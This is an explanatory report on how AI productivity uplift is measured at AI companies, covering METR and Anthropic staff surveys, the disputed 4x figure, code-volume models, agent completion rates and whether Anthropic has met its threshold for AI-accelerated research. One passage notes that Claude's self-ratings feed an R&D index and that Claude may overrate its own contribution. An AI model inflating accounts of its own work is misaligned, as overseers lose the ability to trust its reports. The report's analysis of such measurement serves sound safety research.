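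- The share of work done by AI is a percentage, but it is tempting to convert it. If AI does three quarters of the work, people do only one quarter, which sounds like 4x.

Serial labour acceleration is a kind of uplift in value for a whole company, while current work acceleration is uplift on new tasks. Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful than the same amount of serial acceleration. This makes sense for research, where three extra colleagues can't speed up a series of experiments much if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

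In the worked example, these versions of "4x" would require very different AI:

| Claim | How much faster AI must make coding | Uplift in value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial labour acceleration of 4 | 16 times | 4 |
| Parallel labour acceleration of 4 | Less than 16 times | Less than 4 |
| Current work acceleration of 4 | 7 times | 2.65 |
| AI does three quarters of the work | 3 times | 1.73 |

The bottom row shows the case where AI writes all the code, with finished work measured in the hours it would have taken by hand. AI's share measured in lines of code would be 100%, regardless of the gain in value.

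Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a serial labour acceleration of 4. His own guess was about 1.55, with low confidence. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written shortly before, he guessed that AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would, but that their current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without it. These are one person's guesses about models that newer ones have replaced. If they were roughly right, staff could have truthfully answered "4x" even though the gain in value was well below 2x.

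Serial labour acceleration is also hard to measure, because it means comparing different mixes of work. A reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out that people who worked faster without AI would still write less code than people with AI, and would do more of other kinds of work instead. In the worked example, a researcher who works twice as fast by hand produces 8 units of code and 8 of other work, while the researcher with AI produces 16 and 4. Under the formula, these outputs are equally valuable, but in a real company someone has to judge whether they are, and timing the work can't settle it.

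Even a true serial labour acceleration of 4 would not make AI progress four times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt assumes that the pace of AI research is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times faster. He also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress goes only about 1.75 times faster.

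On these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress would take a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x. Anthropic estimated that it would take about 40x, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. The company may have a very different model of how research works. Or its staff's 4x may have meant something much weaker than serial labour acceleration, in which case the two figures are not comparable.

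### Poor choices and unsound output

People don't always choose their tasks sensibly. Kwa finds it plausible that they spend more time on code than they should because writing it with AI is fun. Suppose the researcher in the example spends seven hours coding and one hour on other work. The day produces 28 units of code and 1 of other work, for a value of √28, or about 5.3. Uplift in value is only 1.3, which is below the supposed minimum of 1.6. Uplift on the new tasks rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so the time saved looks larger even though the researcher has wasted much of the benefit of AI.

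METR lists other reasons why the inequality can fail. People choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about that. People may also spend time on something that isn't worthwhile yet because they expect to get better at it. METR says such effects could even make uplift lower on new tasks than on old ones.

The formulas also count every finished unit of work as sound. If half of the researcher's 16 units of code turn out to be useless, the day is worth √(8 × 4), or about 5.7, and uplift in value falls from 2 to 1.4. If three quarters are useless, there is no gain. The recorded times are the same in either case, so the researcher would still report 1.6 or 2.5. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-assisted code as generally sloppier and less well understood than engineers' own code. It adds that much AI research can tolerate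 this, and that some kinds of error are less common because testing takes less effort.

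## What gains do technical workers and AI companies report?

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and tried to separate speed from value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had 12 years of programming experience, but only 19 months of programming with AI and seven months with AI agents. METR found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts, and paid about 70% of them.

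One question asked how much faster AI made their work. Three others asked about the value of what they produced around March 2026, where "value" meant whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable. Respondents estimated:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
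- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median uplift was between 1.4 and 2 in value, depending on the question, and 3 in speed. The speed uplift may be higher because people use AI for tasks that matter less. METR had expected a bigger gap.

For one of the value questions, respondents also looked back to March 2025 and ahead to March 2027. The medians were 1.3 for 2025, 2 for 2026 and 2.5 for 2027. METR points out that 1.3 is close to the speed-up that developers in its 2025 trial believed they had. But those developers' measured uplift was 0.84, so the agreement only shows that the two groups had a similar impression of AI.

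### Checks on the answers

The answers to two of the value questions should have matched. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that, without AI, they would have produced about half the value. METR was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy. The wording of the question therefore matters a lot, since an uplift of 1.4 is a 40% gain and an uplift of 2 is a 100% gain.

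METR also looked for signs of careless or confused answers, such as working time that added up to 150% or more. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents for having too many of these signs, though only about a third of respondents had none. These checks can't detect someone who consistently believes that AI doubles their output when it doesn't.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep using AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence that AI helps. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate respondents' salaries from their employer and location, and some had offered more than their estimated pay. Employers also receive most of the value of their employees' work. And people may pay for a tool because it makes work more pleasant. Most developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

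METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. They may have adjusted their answers towards the truth because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favours the first explanation. Selection could also have contributed, because METR staff were far more likely to respond than the strangers it emailed, so the staff who responded probably included a larger share of people without strong feelings about AI.

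METR then examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two because their descriptions of what AI had done didn't fit its sense of what agents could do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two hadn't provided enough detail to judge.

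Seven extreme answers barely affect a median, and the people who gave them may be much worse at estimating than the typical respondent. METR still finds averages as high as 2 plausible, though it suspects people would give lower numbers if they thought about the question longer.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

AI companies can ask the same kind of question about models that nobody outside has used. Anthropic has published the most about this. Its 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers used a multiple-choice question, which appears in *Claude at Work Survey*. Staff could report getting less done than before, no significant change, or getting more done in the same time, with increases grouped into bands such as 20–40% and 40–60%.

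On average, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Anthropic found that they spent only slightly less time on each type of task but produced considerably more. They seem to have spent most of the time they saved on more of the same types of work, so the benefit depends partly on how valuable that extra work is.

Anthropic's next surveys, in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were much smaller, with fewer than 20 respondents each. The 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated uplift at 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. Because the sample was so small, leaving out a single respondent who answered 8 would lower the mean to about 2.2.

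The 4x figure for Mythos Preview comes from a March 2026 poll of about 130 people, conducted on Slack according to METR. Anthropic wrote in the April system card that it had asked technical staff about their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". A few huge answers raise a geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average.

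| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Reported uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic staff, 2025 | 132 | How much more they got done in the same time | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff, Opus 4.6 | 16 | Productivity uplift | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | About 130 | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 4 |
| METR survey, March 2026 | 349 | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 (medians) |
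| METR survey, March 2026 | 349 | Speed | 3 (median) |

Anthropic's models improved a lot over this period, so some of the rise from 1.5 to 4 is probably real. But the question, the respondents and the averaging method also changed, so these figures can't show how much of the rise is due to the models.

Some of the difference between Anthropic's 4 and METR's 2 may also be real, since Anthropic's staff used a stronger model that was not publicly available. But 4 is closer to METR's figure for speed than to any of its figures for value, as one would expect if Anthropic's staff were mostly thinking about speed.

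### The dispute over 4x

Greenblatt's main objection to the 4x figure was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it meant. In the Redwood Research post, he complained that the company had not published the question or how long people had spent answering it. It was also unclear whether Anthropic believed the number. The system card said the company took the number seriously and found it consistent with its experience of the model, which could mean almost anything from "staff find this model very useful" to a formal estimate.

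He cared about this because a true serial labour acceleration of 4 would have moved his median forecast for when AI could take over coding from about four years away to 1.3 years. Mythos Preview was also unreleased and seemed much better than public models, so outsiders couldn't easily estimate the speed-up themselves. The survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up work at Anthropic.

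Greenblatt's own guess of about 1.55 is not a measurement either. He guessed about 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic did not think that 4x applied to its overall progress. In its April system card, it estimated that the pace of progress had risen by a factor of less than 2, allowing for limits on computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in a podcast interview that February. His estimate predated Mythos Preview and covered the whole company, not one person's work. It therefore doesn't contradict the staff surveys, but it does show that an individual's uplift is a poor guide to the company's.

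The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic's next system card included an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview, and Greenblatt welcomed the added detail. Anthropic gave the clearest account in June, in its essay *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", but found the overall claim plausible.

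If staff followed these instructions, they left out projects they had taken on only because AI made them easy, which rules out the most generous explanation of the number. They may still have counted low-value extras within their normal projects, such as a dashboard nobody needed.

But excluding new projects also makes a 4x speed-up harder to reach. To finish all their old work four times as fast, a person would need to have spent three quarters of their working time on tasks that AI now does instantly. If AI only made those tasks ten times faster, they would need to have filled five sixths of that time. That could be true of someone who used to write code nearly all day, but it is much less likely for researchers who spend a lot of time deciding what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was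 mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement.

So at least some staff probably overstated their gains, or counted extra output as if it were all equally useful. It is hard to say by how much, because Anthropic doesn't give a number for "somewhat lower", and anything from 1.5 to 3.5 would be lower than 4.

The AI research section of the Mythos 5 card doesn't report a new uplift figure from staff. Anthropic wrote that it combines staff's productivity estimates with measures of usage and output, but keeps most of these private for competitive reasons. It concluded that AI was speeding up the work meaningfully, but that the speed-up fell "well short" of what would double the overall pace of progress. This is more useful than "4x" because it is about the company's progress, but it's even harder for an outsider to check.

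### When staff claims were followed up

In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff said that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each case and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

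Staff in these cases were wrong about what AI had contributed, which is a different mistake from misjudging how long the work took. This mistake could easily affect their survey answers, because someone who believes the model made a discovery by itself will estimate that they would have needed a very long time to make it without AI.

Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed any real contribution by the model that staff had not noticed. Still, every claim it checked shrank or changed, which seems significant.

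The June essay reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That figure is a guess, and no company would have assigned someone to the job for that long. But the drop in errors can be measured whether or not the guess is right, which makes this example harder to dismiss.

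### The survey in the February risk report

Anthropic also used the 16-person survey for Opus 4.6 as safety evidence. For that purpose, the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR found several problems with how Anthropic had asked this question and used the answers.

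The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw no chance had to choose the same answer as someone who thought the chance was 45%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, that would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with the other 11, who might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. Following up only on the worrying answers can move the result in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it thought people might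 feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and put the key question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

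METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It judged the risk to be very low based on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear in response and add the word "modest" to the risk report's description of the improvements. METR updated its review on that basis but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

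In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not do that this time.

These problems would tend to make the model look less capable, while substitution and forgotten waiting time make uplift look too high. Staff surveys therefore aren't biased in just one direction. An employee could sincerely report that AI makes them four times as productive and also underestimate how close it is to replacing a colleague.

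### How far to discount the reports

Some of the reported gains sound more extreme when restated as hours. The median answer in METR's survey was that AI makes people three times as fast, which implies that it saves them 80 hours in every 40-hour week. People might hesitate to report a gain that large if they had to state it in hours. Someone who said that AI saved them ten hours a week would be claiming to work only 1.25 times as fast.

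Even an accurate report of time saved can mislead if AI speeds up only one stage of research. A scientist who comes up with ideas twice as fast but tests them at the same rate doesn't produce more findings. The extra ideas could still be valuable if they let the scientist choose better ones to test.

### How far to discount the reports

Part of the gap between surveys and experiments comes from their dates. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the models were much better. It knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared estimates with timed results for the same people.

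That trial is a poor basis for correcting the surveys, because there's no good reason to think that people overestimate their uplift by a fixed proportion. Its 16 developers were using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well. They believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, about two thirds as much. Applying the same ratio to the surveys would lower METR's range from 1.4–2 to 0.94–1.34, and Anthropic's figure from 4 to about 2.7. The correction also applies to speed, so it wouldn't remove any exaggeration that comes from substitution.

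Trends might be more reliable than levels. If respondents overstate every year by the same factor, the rise from 1.3 to 2 between March 2025 and March 2026 is about right even though both figures are too high. But the bias could easily grow as AI improves, because better models make more low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. Respondents also estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for 2027 with what they report that year.

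Despite these problems, surveys are cheap and quick, and they can cover cases that trials can't. For example, a company can run one about a model it has not released. Trials are also getting more expensive, because participants must do some tasks without AI, and the extra time this takes grows as AI improves. Greenblatt, who strongly criticized the 4x figure, still thinks that carefully collecting the views of employees and managers is one of the best ways to estimate uplift inside AI companies. He would rather hear from a few people who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample of staff who don't.

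The reports are strong evidence that technical workers find AI very useful, and a gain that so many people perceive is unlikely to be entirely imaginary with 2026 models. They are much weaker evidence for any particular number. The median answers from the same 349 people were 1.4, 2 and 3 for the same period of work, so a company can't tell from its workers' estimates whether its research has sped up by half or doubled.

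## Do company-level measurements confirm the reports?

AI companies also keep records that don't depend on how productive anyone feels, such as how much code staff merge, how many tasks AI agents finish and how many benchmark points each new model gains. Anthropic and OpenAI released figures of all three kinds in 2026. None of these figures measures uplift directly, so comparing them with the uplift of 1.4 to 4 that workers report requires further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

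### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa worked out what uplift in value an eightfold increase would imply, using a general version of the formula from the worked example of a researcher's day:

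value = code^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't help with anything else, the uplift in value is M^β, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and the estimated uplift depends heavily on this choice. The same eightfold increase gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%. Any share below a third gives an uplift under 2.

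The answer depends much less on how well code can replace other work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without extra planning and analysis to go with it. When σ is high, code can largely take their place. Kwa varied σ while keeping the eightfold increase fixed:

| σ | How much faster AI must make coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in value |
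| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would also free most of their day for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a modest speed-up would explain the increase. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases. Kwa rules out the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code.

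This stability is partly luck. For σ near 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code volume reached 20 times its old level, the term would be about 1.5, and the estimate would depend a lot on σ.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. That lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

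All of these estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a line in 2023, but AI-written code may be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 in the version with two types of code.

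Wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models aren't much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as code for Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Kwa thinks such code might be 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. And researchers may spend too much of their day producing code because it has become fun. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a fixed factor.

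A change in who contributes code could also distort the average. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if people who code only occasionally stopped contributing. Kwa finds that unlikely. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI doesn't help with work outside coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

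Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Under his formula, an uplift of 1.4 would mean that useful code had only doubled, so three quarters of today's lines would have to be padding or worthless, which seems like a lot. An uplift of 4, the figure from Anthropic's March survey, would require the whole eightfold increase in code to be useful and other work to double too, since √(8 × 2) = 4.

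### Tasks that agents finished

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the completion rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

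The rate varies widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

Staff changed which tasks they chose to delegate over the year, so the rise since March doesn't come only from better models. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of one type of task and 25% of another. If the easier type goes from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 39% to 52% even though the agent hasn't changed.

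The results also depend on what counts as a success. The October figures are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI's September data used a looser standard, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the September charts also excluded uncertain outcomes. For example, if 35 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are uncertain, excluding the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 59%.

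Even an accurate success rate is not an uplift, because people spend time on the failures. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, and it takes c hours to give it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task by hand whenever it fails, then on average

uplift = T ÷ (c + (1 − p) × T)

With a three-hour task and 45 minutes for instructions and checking, a success rate of 79% gives an uplift of 2.2, and 46% gives only 1.3. At 25% the uplift is one, so delegating saves nothing. The 45 minutes is invented, and a failed attempt may still produce something useful. But the example shows how agents can be a big help with one part of a researcher's job and no help with another.

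The sum also assumes that checking catches every failure. An undetected failure goes into the records as a success that saved time. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Mistakes can presumably also get through in the analysis of an experiment.

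OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had more computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from agents.

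In a survey of 101 people in the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% with AI would do as much as the full team without it, AI multiplies output per person by about 1.7. This is still an opinion, but people may answer more carefully when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked about productivity, and the result is well below 4.

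Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs itself. The company reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the figure will be too high. Anthropic's staff made this sort of mistake about Mythos Preview's research contributions.

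### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment at Anthropic examined both the models and the people building them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they had internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used in training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

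The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). With only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace.

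dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change of pace, to 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. dprkay's tentative view is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently.

| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
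| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

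### How much of the faster pace is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. This attribution is a judgement based partly on interviews with staff, so it depends more on people's impressions than the benchmark-based estimate of the pace does.

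Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because METR could not describe some of the evidence it saw, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024): Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Agents weren't good enough then to explain much of the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also doubled.

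This is a serious objection, because it shows that the pace can double without much help from AI. The code figures partly fit it, since Anthropic's models began improving faster around October 2025, before most of the increase in code per contributor. It is much less clear that late reasoning training could have kept the pace up through 2026, when agents were doing a large share of the engineering.

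Hiring could also account for some of the change. METR's report quotes eleven researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80% on different grounds. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of computing power. But the argument holds only if computing power for experiments grew faster than it used to, since steady growth was already contributing to the old pace.

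Another measure, pretraining loss, may eventually help to separate these explanations. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's trend in this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI published its own in November. If loss had also started falling faster, late reasoning training couldn't be the full explanation. However, pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a steady trend wouldn't show that AI assistance had no effect.

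### From faster staff to faster progress

An uplift of 4 for Anthropic's staff and a doubled pace of progress could both be true, because staff are only one input to research and research is only one source of progress. Greenblatt's formula from the Redwood Research post gives the overall pace of progress, with computing power for experiments held fixed, as ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓, where L is serial labour acceleration. If L is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast as before.

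The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and the choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labour | Pace of progress if L is 4 | L needed to double the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

METR's findings help show which row is closest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speed-up of about 2 from extra labour rules out the view that shortages of computing power make more labour nearly useless. Such shortages could still matter at higher speeds. Davidson also accepts that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning.

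Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the calculation in the other direction, from overall progress to labour uplift. If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up progress in algorithms by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times allowing for the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, the labour uplift is the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work.

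Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models. This is strikingly close to 10, but it isn't strong confirmation, because changing the speed-up in algorithms from 2 to 3 more than doubles the answer, and neither figure was measured directly.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, under the version in effect since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI automation rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

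In April and June, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "well short" of a doubling. In its August risk report, it still didn't believe that research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, but it was less confident, partly because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements, as Benzinga (2026) reported. By early November, Anthropic had warned in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

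Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found about twice the earlier pace and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The wording supports this view, since it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling and for AI to be a plausible cause. METR's comparison period also runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, so a comparison with research from before AI helped might show a larger acceleration.

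There are also reasons to doubt it. The interval around 1.9 extends down to 1.5, and the estimate with all developers' models is only 1.4. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, not 2. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster. And if nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, the second condition fails no matter how fast the models are improving.

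Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has probably come close to the threshold and may have crossed it. It is hard to be more precise because the two sides are partly arguing about evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

### How much of the reported uplift this supports

Greenblatt's formula can also convert METR's estimates into a labour uplift that can be compared with what staff report. If P is the pace of progress due to AI alone, relative to the old pace, the required uplift is [1.5 × (P − ⅓)]^(1 ÷ 0.55). This assumes that AECI tracks overall progress and that computing power for experiments adds nothing to P.

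| New pace | Share of the increase due to AI | P | Implied labour uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 | 8.1 |

Under plausible assumptions, company records imply an uplift of anywhere from about 2 to 8. That range includes both the survey answer of 4 and Kwa's 2.5, so the records are consistent with what Anthropic's staff reported, whereas the timed tasks contradicted developers' reports in 2025. The records make an uplift above 2 at Anthropic fairly likely. They can't confirm 4, because the range is wide and because METR's figures run to October, when staff had better models than they did in the March survey.

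This support applies to a company with unreleased models, very large AI budgets and staff who know the tools well. It is only weak evidence about the academics and software engineers in METR's survey, who reported multipliers of 1.4 to 2.

The evidence also mostly covers work with clear criteria for success. METR limits its conclusion to abilities on well-specified tasks and says their connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". At OpenAI, agents took on more work across the stages of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

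In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers still criticised agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so AI's contribution may be spreading beyond engineering. Conceptual research has nothing comparable to count, because more pages of argument aren't necessarily progress and getting a definition right doesn't raise a benchmark score.

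## How often do people accept wrong AI output when the right answer is known?

Company records of finished work include any work whose errors reviewers missed. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, researchers need tasks with known answers. They can then show people a mix of right and wrong output and count how often people accept the wrong output.

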